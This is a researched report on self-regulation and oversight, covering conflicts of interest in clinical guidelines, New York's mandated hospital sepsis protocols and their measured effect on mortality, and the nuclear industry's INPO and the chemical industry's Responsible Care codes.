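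### A public register in Denmark

The campaign's grants from Lilly were publicly known, but the ties of individual experts are harder to trace. In December 2006 a medical journal corrected the incomplete competing-interests statement of Jean-Louis Vincent, a member of the campaign's steering committee who had written an article on sepsis treatment three months earlier. *Correction* (Vincent, 2006) lists grants or fees from 14 companies, including Lilly.

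Readers usually have no way of knowing that a disclosure statement is incomplete. Denmark is an exception, because doctors there must apply to the Danish Health and Medicines Authority before taking money from a drug company, and the authority publishes the doctor's name, the company and the kind of work. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared this register with 45 guidelines on drug treatment from Danish specialty societies. At the time of the study, the register did not include the amounts paid.

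Of the 254 doctors who wrote a set of Danish clinical guidelines, 135 (53%) had a tie to a drug company in the three years before publication. About 8.5% of all Danish doctors had a registered tie. Two guidelines had no conflicted authors, and in eight every author had a conflict. Most of the conflicted authors had worked for a company as a consultant, adviser or employee. Only one guideline contained a disclosure statement, which covered three of its four authors.

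The count misses some company ties and includes some irrelevant ones. The register leaves out single speaking fees and travel costs, and the authority deletes an entry once the work ends, so the team had to combine three versions of the list from different dates. The researchers also counted every listed tie, whether or not the company made anything relevant to the guideline. Denmark may be an extreme case. Six of the 14 societies had a manual for writing guidelines, but none of the manuals covered conflicts of interest, and Bindslev and colleagues note that American guidelines disclose more.

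The researchers didn't need the societies' cooperation, because a law already required both the doctors and the companies to report their dealings to someone else. Anyone with the guidelines and an internet connection could have made the same comparison. The researchers couldn't tell from it whether the ties had affected any of the recommendations.

### Company money and the societies' own policies

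A medical society can have financial interests even if no member of its guideline committee does. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, looked at 95 organisations that had produced 290 guidelines listed on an American government website, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, in 2012. They searched the organisations' websites and sent each organisation a survey, which 65 answered. At least 60 of the 95 received money from drug or device companies. Half of the guidelines had a statement about the finances of committee members, but only four of the 290 disclosed the organisation's own finances.

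Most of the organisations had a conflict-of-interest policy, and the researchers could check some of their claims. Of the 60 that described their procedures, 41 reported a rule that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of those 41 had published a guideline in which most committee members disclosed ties to companies. Some may have adopted the rule after 2012, since the survey began in December 2013. But an organisation can easily adopt such a rule and then neglect it, and only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for handling breaches.

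Organisations with more thorough policies tended to write more cautious guidelines. For each additional procedure in an organisation's policy, its guidelines contained about 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products. If that rate held, five more procedures would mean about 38% fewer (0.91⁵ = 0.62). The difference may be due more to the organisations than to the procedures, because a society careful enough to write a long policy is probably careful about evidence as well.

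### Whether conflicts change recommendations

The best attempt to measure the effect directly is a systematic review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. They found 21 studies that compared documents written by people with and without conflicts of interest. For each type of document, they calculated how much more often authors with conflicts favoured a drug or device, expressed as a relative risk, where 1 means no difference.

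| Type of document | Number pooled | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Suppose that 50 of every 100 guidelines by authors without conflicts of interest recommend a drug. A relative risk of 1.26 implies that 63 of every 100 guidelines by authors with conflicts would recommend it. The interval around that estimate runs from about 47 to about 85, so the evidence from guidelines alone is consistent with a large effect, a small one or none. The combined estimate for all four types of document is more precise, and its interval excludes a relative risk of 1, which would mean no effect.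 But the team decided to combine the four types only after seeing the results, and editorials are very different from guidelines.

The main problem is the studies' methods, not their precision. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the methods of 20 of the 21 studies as inadequate, most often because the documents with conflicts of interest dealt with different drugs or different patients from those without. Companies may also hire doctors who already like their products, in which case the opinion comes before the money. All four estimates point the same way, and it would be surprising if money had no influence, but nobody knows how large its effect on guidelines is.

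Only one study in the review examined a professional interest rather than a financial one. It covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Those with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77), but 12 guidelines are too few to settle the matter. A rule against company payments wouldn't remove this kind of interest, because radiologists earn their living by reading scans whether or not a manufacturer pays them.

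### The Institute of Medicine's standards

In March 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the United States on health, published eight standards for guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) covers the whole process, from the make-up of the committee to keeping the guideline up to date. Three of the standards bear on commercial influence:

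- Under the transparency standard, the organisation explains in detail, and in public, how it developed the guideline and who paid.
- The conflict-of-interest standard asks candidates to declare their interests in writing before the organisation chooses the committee. Members sell relevant investments and leave company advisory boards. People with conflicts should be a minority of the committee and should not chair it, and funders have no role in development.
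- For external review, the committee sends its draft to scientists, clinicians, organisations, patients and the public. It keeps the reviewers' names confidential unless they agree otherwise, and records in writing why it did or didn't change the text in response to each comment.

External reviewers judge whether a guideline is adequate, but they can't veto it. They have leverage because a committee that doesn't act on a serious objection has to give its reasons in writing. The standards were voluntary, though, and the Institute had no power to penalise a society that didn't follow them.

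Compliance with the Institute's requirements was poor. American Medical News (2012) reported on a study of 114 guidelines from the National Guideline Clearinghouse, in which the typical guideline met 44% of the detailed requirements. More than 70% of committee chairs and more than 90% of co-chairs listed a financial conflict. Medical Xpress' *Study finds cancer guidelines do not fully meet IOM standards* (2013) reported that University of Michigan researchers checked 169 cancer guidelines against eight criteria and found that none met all of them and the average met fewer than three. Norris and colleagues compared the conflict-of-interest policies of 37 major guideline producers with seven of the Institute's requirements and found that none satisfied all seven.

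These results are a little unfair to the societies. The Clearinghouse listed guidelines up to five years old, so many in the first study were probably finished before the standards existed. The Michigan team thought some guidelines that failed were really good and asked whether the standards were too strict. Passing or failing on paperwork doesn't prove whether a guideline's advice is sound.

### Who approves a society's guideline

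The Institute's rules focus on the people who write the draft, but a society's leaders may have final approval. Sonis and Chen (2020), in *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies*, examined the manuals and guidelines of 43 American societies, 36 of which produced guidelines based on a systematic review of the evidence. In 27 of the 36, a board or committee representing the whole society had to approve the guideline before publication, but none of the 27 stated the criteria for approval.

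A society's board has good reason to review a guideline that will carry the society's name, since the committee writing it can make serious mistakes. But the board also represents members whose incomes depend on what the guideline recommends. Without written criteria, an outsider can't tell whether the board sent a draft back because the evidence was weak or because the recommendation would leave surgeons with less business. The committee may also soften a recommendation in advance if it expects the board to object. Sonis and Chen have no evidence that a board has sent back a draft for commercial reasons or that a committee has softened one in advance, and they concede that such evidence would be hard to get.

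In 19 of the 27 societies, others could comment before the board decided, but comments help only if the board must consider them. Two societies restrict the board more directly, allowing it to check whether the committee followed the agreed method but not to judge the content. The North American Spine Society's board may edit a guideline only when strong evidence supports the change. The World Health Organization leaves final approval to a separate committee that includes outside experts and checks the method against rules set beforehand. Sonis and Chen think this is a useful model, partly because they doubt American societies would ever hand approval to a fully external body.

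### NICE's audit of its own declarations

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is a public body whose guidelines come from committees of professionals and patients. Committee members declare their own interests, and NICE decides whether each interest calls for disclosure alone, exclusion from a decision or something in between. Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool*, tested whether the declarations were complete. They searched research databases, company records, hospital websites and lists of drug-company payments for each of the 48 panel members who worked on a COVID-19 guideline between March and August 2021.

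The members had declared 126 interests, and the search found another 280. NICE's staff judged 75 of the 280 likely to be relevant and would have asked for more information on ten. Seven would have led NICE to exclude the member from a decision. All seven concerned academic work, such as research on treatments that the guideline covered, and none concerned a payment from a company.

The search could easily have missed payments, because Britain had no equivalent of the Danish register and its drug companies' database named individual doctors only with their consent. The auditors were also experienced NICE staff, and members of the COVID-19 guideline team judged which omissions mattered. An outsider might have judged them differently. An outsider with only the raw count might also have reported a scandal, whereas the insiders knew how NICE applied its policy and could separate seven serious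 omissions from 273 others.

The full search took too long for routine use, so the team designed a shorter version. NICE has since changed its policy to require members to declare all potentially relevant paid work.

### AHCPR and the back-pain guideline

Public funding means guideline writers don't need money from companies, but it leaves them dependent on politicians. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which treatments work and to sponsor guidelines. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back pain. A 23-member panel chaired by an orthopaedic surgeon had concluded that most patients recover without surgery and that few need an operation in the first three months.

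Richard Deyo and colleagues described the reaction in *The Messenger under Attack* (1997). The North American Spine Society criticised the methods of the agency's research on back pain. A back surgeon founded a lobbying group that urged members of Congress to close the agency, and a manufacturer of screws for spinal fusion went to court to block the guideline's publication. In 1995 the agency's opponents in the House of Representatives tried to remove all its funding. The agency survived with a budget cut of between a fifth and a quarter, and in 1996 it stopped sponsoring guidelines.

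The surgeons probably couldn't have done this alone. A new Republican majority was looking for agencies to cut, and many of its members associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health reform. But the surgeons gave Congress a reason to pick AHCPR, and they didn't have to show that the panel had misread the evidence.

In 1999 Congress took "policy" out of the name of the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which became the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The renamed agency no longer wrote guidelines, but it funded the National Guideline Clearinghouse, where several of these research teams had found the guidelines they checked. That funding ended in July 2018, and Sonis and Chen report that the site's summaries are no longer available to the public.

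## New York's rule that hospitals write and follow their own sepsis protocols

Medical societies can recommend a treatment, but they can't make a hospital provide it. In 2013 New York State required every hospital to write its own protocol for recognising and treating sepsis. Hospitals had to send their protocols to a public agency and report how often staff followed them and how many patients died. The agency read the protocols and checked the results.

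### The death of Rory Staunton

In late March 2012 Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old New Yorker, cut his arm diving for a basketball in his school gym. The next day he had a fever, vomiting and leg pain, according to The Irish Times' *Unnoticed infection turns unstoppable*. His paediatrician sent him to a hospital emergency room. In the CDC's *A Mother's Account*, his mother recalls that the doctors there agreed he had a stomach infection, gave him fluids, took blood and sent him home. Nobody read the blood test, which showed very large numbers of immature white cells, a sign of sepsis. He died in intensive care that Sunday evening.

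Doctors already knew how to treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but Rory's doctors failed to recognise it, even though the hospital's laboratory had found a warning sign. His parents set up a foundation and worked with Governor Andrew Cuomo and the state's health department on what became "Rory's Regulations", as the Betsy Lehman Center's *Five Perspectives on Sepsis* recounts.

### What the state fixed and what it left to hospitals

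In a 2018 copy of the rule and its supporting statement, New York State explains that sepsis killed 15% of patients in some hospitals and 37% in others. The rule covered all 228 general hospitals and listed six things that a protocol had to contain:

- a way of screening patients so that staff recognise sepsis early
- criteria for who should receive the treatment and who should not, such as patients who have chosen palliative care
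- goals and time limits for supporting blood pressure and circulation
- separate guidance on giving fluids to infants and children
- a procedure for finding the source of infection and giving antibiotics early
- criteria for using more invasive treatment and drugs that raise blood pressure

The health department put the time limits in guidance, which it could revise as the evidence changed, rather than in the rule itself. In practice, every hospital had to include two bundles of care in its protocol. Within three hours, staff had to take a blood culture, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. Within six hours, they had to give a large dose of fluid to patients with low blood pressure or high lactate, start drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids failed, and measure lactate again. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's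 guidelines recommended much the same care.

Hospitals could add to this minimum and decide how to identify patients with sepsis. Some screened on clinical signs alone, some also required abnormal laboratory results, and others relied on an emergency call to a rapid-response team. Every hospital had to train its staff and submit its protocol by 1 July 2013. Once the department confirmed in a letter that the protocol met the criteria, the hospital had 45 days to put it into effect.

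The rule comes close to what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, except that it created no new penalty. The state measured each hospital's adherence to "its own sepsis protocols", so a hospital could have scored well by writing an easy one. The rule limited how easy a protocol could be by requiring certain contents. Hospitals also had to report deaths, so a hospital that followed a poor protocol perfectly might still stand out.

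### How the state checks and publishes the results

Hospitals report each patient individually, with the date and time of each treatment. The New York State Department of Health's *Overview & Case Reporting* requires them to include every diagnosed case of severe sepsis or septic shock, whatever billing code they used, so a hospital can't leave out a death just because the bill lists a different illness.

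In the early years, the state read patients' charts at a random 10% of hospitals and confirmed more than 98% of the reported cases, so hospitals were not improving their figures by including healthier patients. But checking reported cases is a poor way to find unreported ones. Rory's first visit to the emergency room, for example, would not have been reported because it ended with the wrong diagnosis.

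New York State Department of Health's *Announcements Archive* (2021) describes a later audit, for which the department chose the patients. On 29 April 2019 it sent hospitals the list and gave them until 31 May to supply complete medical records, including laboratory results and progress notes. It then returned the results case by case and set a deadline for corrections. The department usually responded to an error by telling the hospital to correct the data. The state paid for reviewing protocols and building the data system.

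The department also sends hospitals quarterly reports on their performance, a form of audit and feedback. It suspended reporting and audits for 2020 because of COVID-19, but the programme was still running in December 2026.

An annual public report gives each hospital's sepsis death rate, adjusted for how old and ill its patients were. IPRO, which works with the department on the data, describes the first edition as the country's first public report on how individual hospitals manage sepsis. According to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*, the report names hospitals with unusually low death rates as high performers and those with unusually high rates as low performers. The article warns that a hospital's rate also depends on how often it transfers patients, because a death after a transfer isn't counted against the hospital that sent the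 patient. Public rankings could therefore unfairly penalise hospitals that treat many poor and uninsured people.

### Whether faster treatment goes with fewer deaths

The reports gave researchers an unusually large set of treatment times. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 adults treated at 149 New York hospitals between April 2014 and June 2016. The hospitals had started a protocol for each patient within six hours of arrival in the emergency department and completed the three-hour bundle within twelve.

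Of these patients, 82.5% received the bundle within three hours. Each extra hour raised the odds of death in hospital by 4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 5%), after adjusting for age, other illnesses and the severity of the sepsis. At this rate, if 20% of patients die when they receive the bundle immediately, about 23% would die after a five-hour delay (odds of 0.25 × 1.04⁵ = 0.30). The result for antibiotics alone was almost the same. The time taken to finish the first large dose of fluid made no clear difference.

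Nobody assigned patients to fast or slow treatment, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Patients with obvious symptoms are easier to diagnose quickly, and may have a different chance of surviving, than patients with vague symptoms. The sickest patients also tend to get fluids first, which could hide a benefit from giving fluids early. Two of the researchers worked for the health department that ran the programme, though that doesn't make the statistics wrong.

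Seymour and colleagues' results support the standard, or at least its emphasis on antibiotics. They don't show that the rule made hospitals faster, because every patient in the study arrived after it took effect. *Decoding Sepsis* cites improvements at 183 New York hospitals over 27 months of the programme. Completion of the three-hour bundle rose from 53.4% to 64.7% and of the six-hour bundle from 23.9% to 30.8%, while adjusted mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4%. The 11-point rise for the three-hour bundle is well above the median for audit and feedback in randomised trials, but these figures have no comparison group. At the end of the period, more than a third of patients still did not receive the full three-hour bundle.

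### Why the comparison with other states matters

Sepsis deaths were falling in many places before 2013, so deaths in New York could easily have fallen without the rule. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rule at the time. The study used billing records for 1,012,410 adult admissions to 509 hospitals between January 2011 and September 2015. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded the work.

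The table gives deaths in hospital within 30 days for every 1,000 sepsis patients, before any adjustment.

| | Before April 2013 | From April 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 263 | 220 | −43 |
| Four control states | 220 | 191 | −29 |

Deaths fell by 43 per 1,000 patients in New York and by 29 per 1,000 in the control states, which had no rule, a difference of 14. Researchers studying New York alone might have credited the rule with preventing all 43 deaths.

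Kahn and colleagues then adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals, the season and earlier trends. They extended the trends from before April 2013 in New York and the control states, and measured how far later mortality departed from them. By the last quarter of the study, New York's mortality was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected relative to the control states (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4), more than twice the raw difference. The adjusted estimate is larger because New York's death rate had been falling more slowly than the control states' before the rule, and the researchers assumed that this would have continued without it.

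That assumption may be wrong. When the researchers used only control states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer patients. However, all ten quarterly estimates favoured New York, and the researchers had published their main analysis plan before receiving the final data. The rule probably did reduce deaths, but the 3.2-point estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

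Mortality was also already 2.0 points lower than expected between April and June 2013, before the deadline for submitting protocols. Hospitals may have acted early, since the state had announced its plans and several hospital groups were running their own sepsis programmes. Moving the start of the comparison back by six months gave similar results. Still, some of the improvement may have come from those programmes, or from the attention Rory's death had drawn to sepsis.

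The health department claims that the protocols saved more than 16,000 lives between 2015 and 2019, Cheney reports in *Mandatory Hospital Sepsis Protocols Save Thousands of Lives*. New York had about 75,000 admissions a year in Kahn and colleagues' data. If the 3.2-percentage-point reduction in mortality had continued for five years, it would have prevented about 12,000 deaths (range roughly 3,700 to 20,200). The department's figure is therefore possible but towards the high end.

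### Changes in who counts as having sepsis

Hospitals can lower their sepsis death rate without saving anyone by counting milder cases as sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients and 263 die. If it also counts 200 patients with milder illness, 10 of whom die, the death rate falls from 26.3% to 22.8%, even though the same patients have died.

To address this objection, Kahn and colleagues identified sepsis from codes for infection and organ failure, so their count didn't depend on whether a hospital had used the word "sepsis". They also tested whether the proportion of all adult admissions that met this definition changed with the rule, and found no sign that it had. The number of sepsis admissions per quarter rose by about 21% in New York, compared with about 24% in the control states.

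A change in how hospitals recorded other illnesses is harder to rule out as an explanation. The proportion of New York's sepsis patients with at least four other conditions rose from 58.7% to 67.0%, but it hardly changed in the control states. If New York's hospitals had only become more thorough about recording old diagnoses, their patients would appear sicker in the records than before, and the adjusted death rate would be too low. Kahn and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result because the adjusted and unadjusted figures followed a similar pattern. They also had no data on deaths after patients left hospital, although New York's hospitals didn't start sending a larger share of patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities.

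### Antibiotics for patients without sepsis

Doctors under pressure to treat sepsis quickly may give antibiotics to people who turn out not to have it. In an editor's note on Kahn and colleagues' study, Demetrios Kyriacou recalls an earlier American standard that called for giving pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours. Researchers later found that more patients were being misdiagnosed with pneumonia and given antibiotics they didn't need, and the body responsible for the standard revised it. England's health service tied part of hospitals' budgets to giving antibiotics within an hour of a sepsis diagnosis. According to a critical commentary, *Sepsis*, antibiotic use in emergency departments then rose markedly, including the use of drugs that the same scheme was trying to restrict.

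Kahn and colleagues checked for harm by counting infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that often multiplies after antibiotics. The rate among New York's sepsis patients fell by 1.8 percentage points relative to the control states. This is reassuring about those patients, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the study didn't include people who received antibiotics for suspected sepsis but didn't have it.

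As a side effect, use of central venous catheters, tubes that run into a large vein, was 4.8 percentage points higher in New York than expected. During the study, a large trial cast doubt on the intensive treatment for which doctors often used these catheters. Hospitals in the control states sharply reduced their use, while New York's hospitals cut back much less. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the regulations offset the trial's influence. A written protocol can keep an old practice going even when hospitals have a duty to update the protocol, as they do in New York.

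### The weaker results for the federal measure

In October 2015 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, introduced a national sepsis measure called SEP-1, which requires hospitals to document whether they gave each patient a set bundle of care. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covers 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals, from two years before the measure to two years after. Lactate testing rose immediately. Antibiotic use continued on its earlier trend, and the proportion of patients who died or went into hospice care did not improve.

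Critics also object to the paperwork. The commentary *Sepsis* cites a review that counted up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for a single patient. The same review found no good evidence that SEP-1 improves survival.

These results weaken the general case for sepsis mandates, but they don't overturn New York's results. The state had more room to improve, since its death rate before the rule was well above that of the control states, and Kahn and colleagues warn that places with better care might gain less. The national measure also arrived later, when antibiotic use was already rising. It only required hospitals to report on a federal list of steps, whereas New York's hospitals also had to write a protocol, get it through a state review and train their staff to use it. In Revenue Cycle Advisor's *New York’s sepsis protocols lower death rates, according to JAMA study*, the first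 reason Kahn gives for the regulations' success is that all hospitals had to implement protocols.

A less favourable explanation is that the SEP-1 researchers used clinical signs of suspected sepsis, which are harder to change through coding than the billing records used in the New York comparison. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

### Which parts of the rule made it bind

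New York hospitals had to have a sepsis protocol that included the required treatments. They couldn't choose which charts the auditors read or keep their death rates private. California later imposed a similar rule on AI developers, requiring them to write and follow their own safety frameworks. New York had a great advantage in enforcing its rule because sepsis deaths are common enough to count.

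The research doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every hospital became subject to the whole package at about the same time and Kahn and colleagues could test only its combined effect. Most of the improvement might have come from training, or from hospitals knowing that the state would read the figures. Publication of hospitals' results probably explains little of the measured improvement, at least directly. IPRO describes the first public report as the product of three years' work, which would date it to 2016 or later, after the study's data end. Hospitals may have improved in anticipation of it.

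A better test would introduce the parts separately, for instance by asking some hospitals only to report and others to both report and submit a protocol for review. Comparisons like Kahn and colleagues' are becoming harder to repeat, because New Jersey, one of the four control states, has since adopted its own sepsis mandate.

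## Industry codes in nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear and chemical industries wrote safety codes without a state order, unlike New York's hospitals, which wrote sepsis protocols because the state required them. Each industry acted after an accident that turned the public against all its companies. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. INPO has the better reputation, but it publishes very little that outsiders could use to test it. Responsible Care is much easier to test, and most of the results are discouraging.

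### How INPO works

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside it but has no legal powers. The utilities that run the reactors fund and govern INPO. According to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, member companies elect its board each year, and the board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of those companies.

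INPO's standards describe good practice in broad terms. One from the 1980s asks managers to watch what goes on at the plant and use what they see to improve it. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits a plant, observes the work and compares it with each standard. The team writes up its findings and recommends changes, and INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

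The utility doesn't publish the rating, but its competitors hear it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explains that chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. INPO has the ratings read out there plant by plant, which embarrasses the head of a badly run plant in front of the few dozen people who best understand the ratings. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told the reporter that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about its coal-fired ones.

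Insurance adds some financial pressure. In 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures nuclear plants, asked Philadelphia Electric to share every INPO evaluation as a condition of cover. The Philadelphia correspondence establishes only that NEIL received the reports, though writers on INPO often make the plausible claim that a low rating also raises a plant's premium. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks far better of INPO than of the NRC, believes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators must also share the cost of an accident at any one plant if it exceeds that plant's own liability cover.

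The NRC may read INPO's evaluations. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was using them as a substitute for its own inspections. The NRC did sometimes refrain from warning the industry about a safety problem because INPO had already done so.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Outsiders rarely learn how INPO deals with a bad plant. They know how it dealt with Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in Pennsylvania, mainly because of a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The company's chief operating officer forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and it ended up in the agency's public files.

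In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant was getting worse. It told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later INPO rated the plant 5. Everett's managers reacted defensively, so Pate sent a special letter and then a small team to check on progress, and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to see Everett and Austin in private. In October 1986 INPO inspected again, saw some improvement and improved the rating to 4.

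During the months that followed, operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO's team had blamed a series of mishaps on weak supervision but had not discovered how bad the night shifts were. The company had placed six General Electric engineers on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, and these engineers discovered the problem. They told Philadelphia Electric's managers, without result, and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists among the reasons the operators' inattention and the failure of plant and corporate management to notice and correct it.

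Philadelphia Electric removed the plant manager and several operators and supervisors, and told the NRC that the problem was at the plant, not at headquarters. The NRC's chairman rebuked the company's executives in September 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard the chairman give. According to Pate, the chief operating officer said afterwards that the meeting had gone about as expected.

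Pate thought the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC without producing lasting change. In December he asked to see the records of its internal investigation. The company refused at first, then let an INPO manager read them at its offices. At least one interviewee had described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and the records also contained accounts of video games and rubber-band fights.

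In the January letter, Pate told the directors that corporate management was at fault, and that the operators had been punished while nobody at headquarters had. He also asked Everett to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Everett and Austin left the company that year. In April 1989 the NRC voted to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in the NRC's history.

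The case is mixed evidence of INPO's power. INPO identified the right problem 27 months before the shutdown and repeatedly told the right people, but they didn't fix it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, they have the order of events wrong. The engineers' reports led to the shutdown, and Pate's letter reached the NRC ten months later.

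INPO mattered more after the shutdown. The NRC could keep the reactors closed, but Pate told the directors in writing that their chief executive was a large part of the problem. They could hardly ignore the letter, because the plant was idle and their insurer and regulator would soon receive it too.

The standard account of INPO is more favourable. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes its work as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which help show how peer pressure feels to the people under it but are a poor way to measure how many accidents it prevents. INPO's effect is also hard to isolate because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same period.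 INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for the industry's improvement (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, American Nuclear Society, 2026).

### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

Bhopal damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with Union Carbide, because most people did not distinguish one company from another. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studies industry codes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe.

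Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

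The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no required results. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste but left the amount to each company, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian report on the programme, had already warned that companies might leave the effort to others.

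### Members compared with non-members

American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government, so researchers could measure members' releases without data from the association. King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The number of member firms in the sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

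King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. Big plants also emit more than small ones, so for each year and line of business they predicted a plant's emissions from its number of employees, then recorded how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm improves on this measure only if its plants' emissions fall relative to those of similar plants elsewhere.

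Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved less than non-members. The difference each year was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. The difference in total emissions was more striking. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the average member.

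When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Few firms changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers in the early years. The results are good evidence that membership didn't speed up pollution cuts and weak evidence that it slowed them.

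Because firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, comparisons of members with non-members can mislead. A firm with plants that are hard to clean up may join for the good publicity, and its slow progress would then be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this problem with a larger sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting the plant under study. For example, if local politicians force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it has to do that work anyway, but the pressure shouldn't directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution still changes, membership is a more likely cause.

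The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The size of that estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no significant average effect, with a margin of error from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be a small effect for a programme with six codes. The method also assumes that a company doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey. If companies do this, the estimate in this example would make the programme look better than it is.

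King and Lenox suggest that a firm might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership in the industry code partly protects it from outside pressure. A member can point to the code when regulators or campaigners complain, and outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all of them are members. Managers under less pressure have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

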